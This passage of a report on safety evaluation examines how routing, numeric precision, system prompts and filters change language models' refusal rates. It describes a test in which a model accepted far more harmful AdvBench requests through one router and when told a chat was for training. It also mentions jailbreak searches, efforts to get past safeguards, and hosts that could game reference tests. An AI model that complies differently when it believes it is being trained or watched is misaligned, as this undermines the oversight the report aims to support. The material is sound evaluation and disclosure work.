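In June 2026, a researcher sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to a closed model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, both through OpenRouter and directly to Google, at the same time and with the same settings. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, and each request carried a label indicating that the conversation would be used for training. According to the median of eleven AI judges, the model gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

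The difference was too consistent to be chance. By a stricter measure, which required an explicit statement of acceptance, the model accepted 51 requests through OpenRouter that it refused through Google, and none the other way round. When the researcher ran both halves of the test through OpenRouter, disagreements split evenly, nine in each direction. The two routes behaved alike on the 14 most dangerous requests, with the model accepting 2 through one and 1 through the other. Nearly all of the gap came from requests about things like hacking, fraud and piracy.

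OpenRouter also lets users choose between two Google services, labeled Vertex and AI Studio. Both reported the same dated version of the model, but one accepted 27 requests and the other 2. The number of requests accepted through OpenRouter also changed over twelve days, even though the version string stayed the same. The successive counts were 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19. The later counts come from single runs at temperature 1, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

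The researcher says the result shows that such gaps exist, not how common they are. It covers one model name, one router and one unusual system prompt, and the labels for the two Google services come from OpenRouter. The conversation's label mattered about as much as the route. On the Vertex route, acceptances fell from 24% to 4% when the label marked the conversation as private.

### Separating precision from filters and routing

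With an open-weight model, a tester can measure these effects separately by running a private copy without filters, once in BF16 and once in the host's number format:

rounding effect = refusal rate of the private copy in the host's format − refusal rate of the private copy in BF16

other effects = refusal rate at the host − refusal rate of the private copy in the host's format

Suppose a tester's private copy refuses 95% of harmful requests in BF16 and 94% in FP8, while the host's FP8 version refuses 85%. Rounding explains 1 point of the 10-point drop. The other 9 points come from the template, filters, settings, software or a different model version. The tester can match the template and settings to narrow down the cause.

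This works only if the host discloses its format, and it is less reliable at 4 bits. Kaya's experiments showed that one 4-bit copy of a model can refuse more often than the original while another refuses less often, so the tester would need the host's exact file.

For some of the cases above, the cause is fairly clear without such a test. Azure's low math score came from a setting, and the filter messages in RefusalBench came from outside the model. The cause is harder to establish in the Gemini case, because nobody outside Google can run a private copy. The researcher argues that rounding errors are symmetric, so they would produce disagreements in both directions and can't explain the gap. But Kaya's results showed that rounding can shift answers mostly in one direction.

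There is better evidence for a hidden instruction or policy. On the AI Studio route, the model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in 30 of the 203 cases where it gave a reason for refusing, although the researcher's system prompt contained no such rule. On the Vertex route, it cited the rule in none of 129 cases. Rounding errors are unlikely to make a model cite the same specific rule repeatedly. But the model may have invented the rule, and the researcher leaves open whether the routes differed in their instructions, weights or something else. Switching off Google's adjustable content filter left the acceptance rate about the same, so the filter was not the cause.

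### What each remedy misses

**Pinning a host** means telling the router to use one named host and never switch. This is free and prevents a test from mixing several systems, but if the host is faulty, the results will be consistently wrong. In the original R1 experiment, the settings allowed two hosts but every request went to Targon, so the gibberish looked like a stable property of the model.

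A pinned host can also change its system or ignore the user's settings. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) checked how several providers handled settings before an audit and found four cases where the behavior contradicted the documentation. In one, a model exceeded a supposedly hard limit on output length 39-fold. Another provider rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6, so nobody could run a greedy test there.

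**Reference tests** such as the Kimi Vendor Verifier compare a host's scores with the developer's. OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss, which Willison recommends because small errors in tool-calling formats are hard to diagnose. These tests are good at finding wrong settings and broken templates, but they miss any behavior they don't measure, including refusals, and any change the host makes afterwards. A host that recognizes the test could also run it on a better system than its customers get. Repeating the tests independently would help, but the terms of service may forbid it. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", according to Abraham and Bucknall.

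**Model equality testing** asks whether a host's answers could have come from a trusted reference copy of the model. The tester samples many answers from each to the same prompts and compares them:

difference = (average similarity among host answers) + (average similarity among reference answers) − 2 · (average similarity between host and reference answers)

If the two systems are the same, the difference should be close to zero. To judge how large a difference chance can produce, the tester shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, that suggests the systems differ.

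This method needs no judge and can detect changes that don't affect benchmark scores. But it covers only the prompts the tester chose, so a test made up of cooking questions would miss a filter that blocks questions about toxins. If a fault affects 1% of prompts, a random set of 25 will include an affected prompt only 22% of the time, while a set of 330 will include one 96% of the time. A detected difference also isn't necessarily a safety problem, because with enough samples the test could pick up harmless rounding. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a host can appear to have swapped the model when it has only added its own system prompt. Finally, the method requires a reference copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

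**A hash of the weights** is a short fingerprint computed from the weight file. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available, which shows that the approach is practical. The user still has to trust that the server loads the file with that hash.

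A hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed Azure's ignored setting, a wrong template, a rounded KV cache or a filter, because none of these changes the weights file. It can also cause a false alarm, since a harmless 8-bit copy has a different hash from the original. The researcher behind the Gemini test proposes that every answer come with a signed record covering the system prompt and filter version as well as the weights. Secure hardware can already verify what software a server is running, so the proposal needs no new cryptography, but providers would have to be willing to include the prompt and filter version. An outsider could use the record to check whether the system that answered was the one someone had tested, but would still need a safety test of that exact system.

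## What labs disclose, and what a safety result should record

A record of the system that answered a user is useful only if the published safety result also describes the system the developer tested. Developers publish most of these results in system cards, which describe the tests and the model's behavior at length but give few of the engineering details that can change whether the model refuses a request.

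### Four documents from 2026

The table covers Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), and Moonshot AI's model card for the open-weight *Kimi K2.6*. Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors in November. "Not given" means the information is missing from the general descriptions of training and testing and from the main results on harmful requests, where a reader would look first.

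| Detail | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training precision | Not given | Not given | Not given | Partly (INT4 method) |
| Optimizer | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Serving precision | Not given | Not given | Not given | INT4 weights |
| KV cache format | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Sampling settings | "Default", for capability tests | Not given | Reasoning effort, for some tests | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 |
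| Number of runs | Five for most capability tests, not given for refusals | Not given | Not given | 10 for coding, 3 for vision |
| Is the tested version the released one? | Final snapshot, near-final system prompt | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Production filters during refusal tests | Off | Off | Off | No refusal tests |

Moonshot gives the number format because hosts need it to run the model. NVIDIA also published the 4-bit training format of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot's card has the most engineering detail but no safety results, so readers can't relate that detail to refusals. Moonshot also ran its tests with a top-p of 1.0 but recommends 0.95 to users, a setting that makes the server drop the least probable tokens.

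Anthropic is the only one of the three companies to state that it tested the final snapshot. It also tested Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests without one, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's chat website with a near-final version of the production system prompt. The share of harmful answers was therefore about eleven times as high without the prompt. This effect is larger than most of those measured for 8-bit weights or batching, so it is more important for a safety result to record the system prompt than the number format.

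The same table in Anthropic's card includes something close to a repeat measurement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Without a system prompt, they scored 96.94% and 97.09%, each with a margin of about 0.2 points. If the production safeguards were off for both, as they were for Fable 5.1, these are two measurements of the same model, and they differ by only 0.15 points.

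OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results are harder to interpret because the main table omits the number of conversations in each category. All seven models' scores for gore are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the category has 65 conversations. If so, the drop from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to six conversations, and chance could easily produce it. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.600, a drop of 13 conversations from GPT-5.5, which is harder to attribute to chance.

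Comparing scores from one card to the next isn't reliable either. OpenAI takes its scores for older models from recent snapshots and warns that they may differ from the values in previous cards. Anthropic's scores for older models also change when it updates its tests. A difference in a score between two cards could come from a change in the model, the test or the serving stack.

Labs also make mistakes with settings in their own tests. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic listed the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on a business simulation and fixed it within two days. Both corrections appear in public change logs, which is good practice. People can notice a wrong setting only if it has been recorded.

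### Several systems behind one name

Both companies turned off their production filters for the refusal tests. OpenAI did so because it wants the model itself to meet the safety bar, which is sensible. But users get the model and the filters together, and the filters affect more than refusals. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports capability scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, which is closer to what users experience.

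When one of Fable 5's new filters is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. The API did not switch models by default. Someone testing through the app could therefore record refusals from two models under one name.

Refusal rates can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. A refusal rate measured through one account may not hold for another.

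OpenAI has a good method for checking how closely a test resembles production. In what it calls deployment simulation, it takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last answer and has a model write a new one. An automatic labeler then counts violations. To validate the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new answers in its own past conversations and compared the violation rates of the new and original answers. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, mostly within what chance would produce. Because the same model wrote both sets of answers, the comparison measures the gap between the test and production systems. The same procedure would work for a new cache format or type of chip.

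### What laws and standards require

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

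The documentation required by Annex XI covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the "key design choices" and the reasons for them, the data, the computing power and the energy used. For models with systemic risk, the annex adds a detailed description of the evaluations, their results and limitations, any adversarial testing, and how the system's software components fit together. It doesn't list number formats, caches or sampling settings. A regulator could argue that training precision is a key design choice and that the description of the components should include filters, but a developer could leave out the cache format and still be complying in good faith.

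The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of a model's identity, such as a hash of the weights or the address of the service. Under the safety chapter, signatories commit to evaluations that others can reproduce, and the suggested evidence includes documentation of the computing environment. They must also update their safety report when something materially undermines its conclusions. The safety chapter comes closest of these texts to requiring a description of the serving stack, but it applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of the evidence goes to the EU's AI Office instead of the public.

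California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic has one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

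In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* for public comment. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, including statistical uncertainty. A list of serving settings would fit most naturally in this guidance, because it already covers how a tester configures a model.

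McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, also voluntary, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It specifies that a report should give the model version, the active safety measures, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Most of this also applies to tests of refusals. Extending the standard to cover them would mainly mean adding the number formats, the serving software and the differences from production.

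Outside auditors may soon see more than the public does. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire them by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could also miss differences between the system that was tested and the one in use.

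### A minimum record for one result

Training details and serving details belong in separate records. A refusal test measures finished weights, so another tester can repeat it with the weights and the serving stack, without knowing the optimizer. Training details help explain a result or predict a problem. They stay the same for every test of a model, so a developer can record them once: the number formats and optimizer at each stage, the effective batch size, any gradient compression, the format used to generate answers in reinforcement learning, the measured training–inference mismatch, and the outcome of checks on what graders could see.

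Each safety result then needs its own short record. Here is one for an invented refusal test of an invented model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 95.4% of harmful requests refused (95% interval 94.2% to 96.6%) |
| Model and date | Heron-30B, released version, hash of weights on file, October 5, 2026 |
| Prompts | 1,000 harmful requests, 500 harmless requests that look suspicious, 500 math questions, all in English |
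| Instructions and limits | Production system prompt, version 12; standard template; up to 8,000 tokens per answer |
| Filters, routing and account | Filters off; the same model answers every request; ordinary adult account |
| Number formats | Weights and KV cache in FP8 (E4M3), other arithmetic in BF16 |
| Hardware and software | Two H100 GPUs; vLLM, exact version on file; normal traffic; standard batching |
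| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, three answers per prompt |
| Judge | Model and version on file; people agreed with 194 of 200 verdicts |
| Controls | 3.0% of harmless requests refused, 88.2% of math questions correct |
| Same prompts with weights and cache in BF16 | 95.9% refused; majority verdict changed on 17 harmful requests, 11 of them toward compliance |
| Known differences from production | Filters off; some users get answers from another type of chip |

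The BF16 row is the most informative for efficiency choices. If rounding had no preferred direction, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The 95% interval for the half-point fall runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.3. The test therefore does not establish whether FP8 had any effect, but a loss of 2 points is unlikely.

The last row prevents the most common misreading. Testers can't always follow Kadadekar's advice to test on the exact production serving stack before release, so the record should list how the test stack differs from the production one. This row and the hash would supply much of the information that the review of 13 providers found missing.

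### How many prompts a test needs

A test that finds no change still leaves room for a small one. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero flips in 3,000 prompts puts the flip rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Zero flips in 330 prompts only puts it below 0.9%, a limit well above the 0.16% that Kadadekar estimated for batching.

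To detect a fall in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂ with different prompts on each setup, a tester needs about

prompts per setup = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes 7.85 · (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts per setup.

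Using the same prompts on both setups takes far fewer, because prompts that the model always refuses add no noise to the comparison:

prompts ≈ 7.85 · (share of verdicts that flip) / (net change)²

The table assumes that 1% of verdicts flip toward refusal and that the remaining flips go toward compliance.

| Refusal rate falls from 95% to | Different prompts, per setup | Same prompts on both setups |
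|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8,200 | 2,400 |
| 93% | 2,200 | 780 |
| 90% | 430 | 220 |
| 85% | 140 | 90 |

A typical test with 330 prompts can detect the large losses that Kadadekar found in some 4-bit models, but it would usually miss a 2-point fall. Testing both setups on the same prompts helps less when more verdicts flip in both directions between them. If 10% of verdicts flip, detecting a 2-point fall takes almost 2,000 prompts.

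Several answers to one prompt count for less than the same number of answers to different prompts. With m answers per prompt, the equivalent number of independent answers is

total answers / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. The influence-operations test in Anthropic's card has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If ρ were 0.3, those 160 conversations would be worth about 43 independent ones. Adding scenarios would improve the estimate more than adding conversations.

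Detecting a change in rare failures takes much larger samples. In OpenAI's simulation, sexual content that violates its policy rose from 0.05% of answers with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting this change with the same error rates takes about 235,000 answers from each model, which is feasible with stored conversations and automatic labels but not with handwritten prompts.

### When a change requires a retest

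A retest rule has to separate harmless changes from risky ones without a full evaluation each time. The following one uses three levels.

1. **Run the full set of refusal tests** if the weights change, or if a new rounding of the weights, system prompt, prompt template or filter goes into use. These have produced the largest measured effects.
2. **Run a short comparison on the same prompts** after any other change to the serving stack, such as a new cache format, chip, sampling default or version of the serving program.
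3. **Only log the change** if answers to a fixed set of prompts stay the same to the last bit in batch-invariant mode, and production uses that mode too.

In the short comparison, testers need to judge only the answers whose text has changed. Without batch-invariant mode, some answers will differ even when the system hasn't changed, so testers should first run the old system twice to measure normal variation.

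The short comparison needs a threshold below which the developer accepts a change. A reasonable one for ordinary harmful requests is a 2-point fall in the refusal rate or a doubling of unsafe answers, whichever is smaller. The doubling limit matters for models that rarely fail. For Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's website, where 0.47% of answers were harmful, a 2-point fall would multiply harmful answers by about five. This stricter limit requires a larger test, because detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 different prompts per setup.

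A change should pass only if the 95% interval excludes a fall as large as the threshold. Passing any change that shows no significant difference would reward small tests, since a test with 50 prompts almost never finds one. The invented FP8 system passes because the low end of its interval is a fall of 1.3 points. If a change has no effect and flips 4% of verdicts, a test with 780 prompts will pass it 80% of the time, and one with about 1,300 will pass it 95% of the time. The new system must also not refuse many more harmless requests.

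A company should compare each new version with the system tested in the original safety evaluation. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten changes that each lower the refusal rate by 1 point could all pass, even though the rate falls by 10 points in total.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The higher price suggests that the speed comes from smaller batches or more hardware per user rather than from arithmetic that takes less compute, though this is only a guess. If so, refusals should hardly change. Under the rule, fast mode would still count as a separate system until a short comparison had cleared it.

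Some changes are unintended, as when Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. Running a small fixed test through the production system every week would help detect these changes, although it would miss faults that affect very few requests.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably object that some of these details are trade secrets. Batch sizes, the mix of chips and the load on each server would help a competitor estimate what an answer costs to produce, and details of a reinforcement learning system may be very valuable. The objection is weaker for the number format, since NVIDIA and Moonshot publish theirs. A statement such as "8-bit weights, 8-bit cache, filters off" reveals little. The objection doesn't apply to the number of prompts, the number of runs or the sampling settings.

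Security is a good reason to withhold other details. Someone who knows a filter's exact version and threshold can look for requests that just get past it. Publishing the harmful prompts would also spoil the test, because developers could train on them. Disclosing the cache format gives attackers less help, because they can't search for a closed model's vulnerable requests offline without its weights, and they can already try every common format on an open-weight model.

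Tiered disclosure handles both concerns. The public gets the result, the general number formats, the sampling settings, the sample sizes and the known differences from production. Auditors and regulators get the hashes, software versions, system prompt, filter settings, raw answers and training record, and must keep them confidential. If the company withholds something from the public version, it says so and explains why, as California's law already requires for redactions.

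A company can also publish a hash of the confidential record on the day of the test. An auditor who sees the record later can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the record since. The record should include a long random string so that outsiders can't guess likely entries and check each guess against the hash. The hash can't prove that the original record was accurate, so auditors also need permission to send their own prompts through the production system and compare its settings with the record.

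The cost depends on the kind of test. Generating three answers to each of 1,000 harmful requests, at 5,000 tokens per answer including the reasoning, takes 15 million tokens. That costs $600 at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, not including the cost of judging the answers. Most of the record's fields are already in configuration files, so a program can fill them in.

Long tests and expert work take too much time and computing power to repeat for each software update. One outside team spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request in GPT-5.6. Labs can instead save the attacks that worked and replay them, as OpenAI does when it tests new models against old jailbreaks. Replaying them after a serving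 change would show whether a repaired weakness had come back, though it wouldn't find new ones.

Testing every combination of settings is also impossible. Three types of chip, three weight formats, two cache formats and four software versions make 72 combinations. Starting from one baseline and changing one setting at a time takes nine tests, and a company can add the combinations that serve the most users. This method could miss two changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. Prasad and Pal found little sign of such an interaction between rounding and temperature, but few people have tested other pairs of settings. The objection is strongest for developers of open-weight models, who can't test systems that strangers build. For those systems, the host should produce its own record, and the developer can help by publishing the prompts for a short comparison or running them on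 request.

The effects of batching and 8-bit weights are mostly too small to matter, which is the most substantive objection to recording them. But some conversions to 4 bits do have effects that matter, and nobody can tell whether a new system's effects matter without measuring them once.

A small average effect can matter when an attacker keeps trying. If a change raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 0.2%, the refusal rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, far below any sensible threshold for ordinary requests. But over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 86%. The threshold should therefore be stricter for requests where one answer could do great harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and people should read every new unsafe answer regardless of the average effect.
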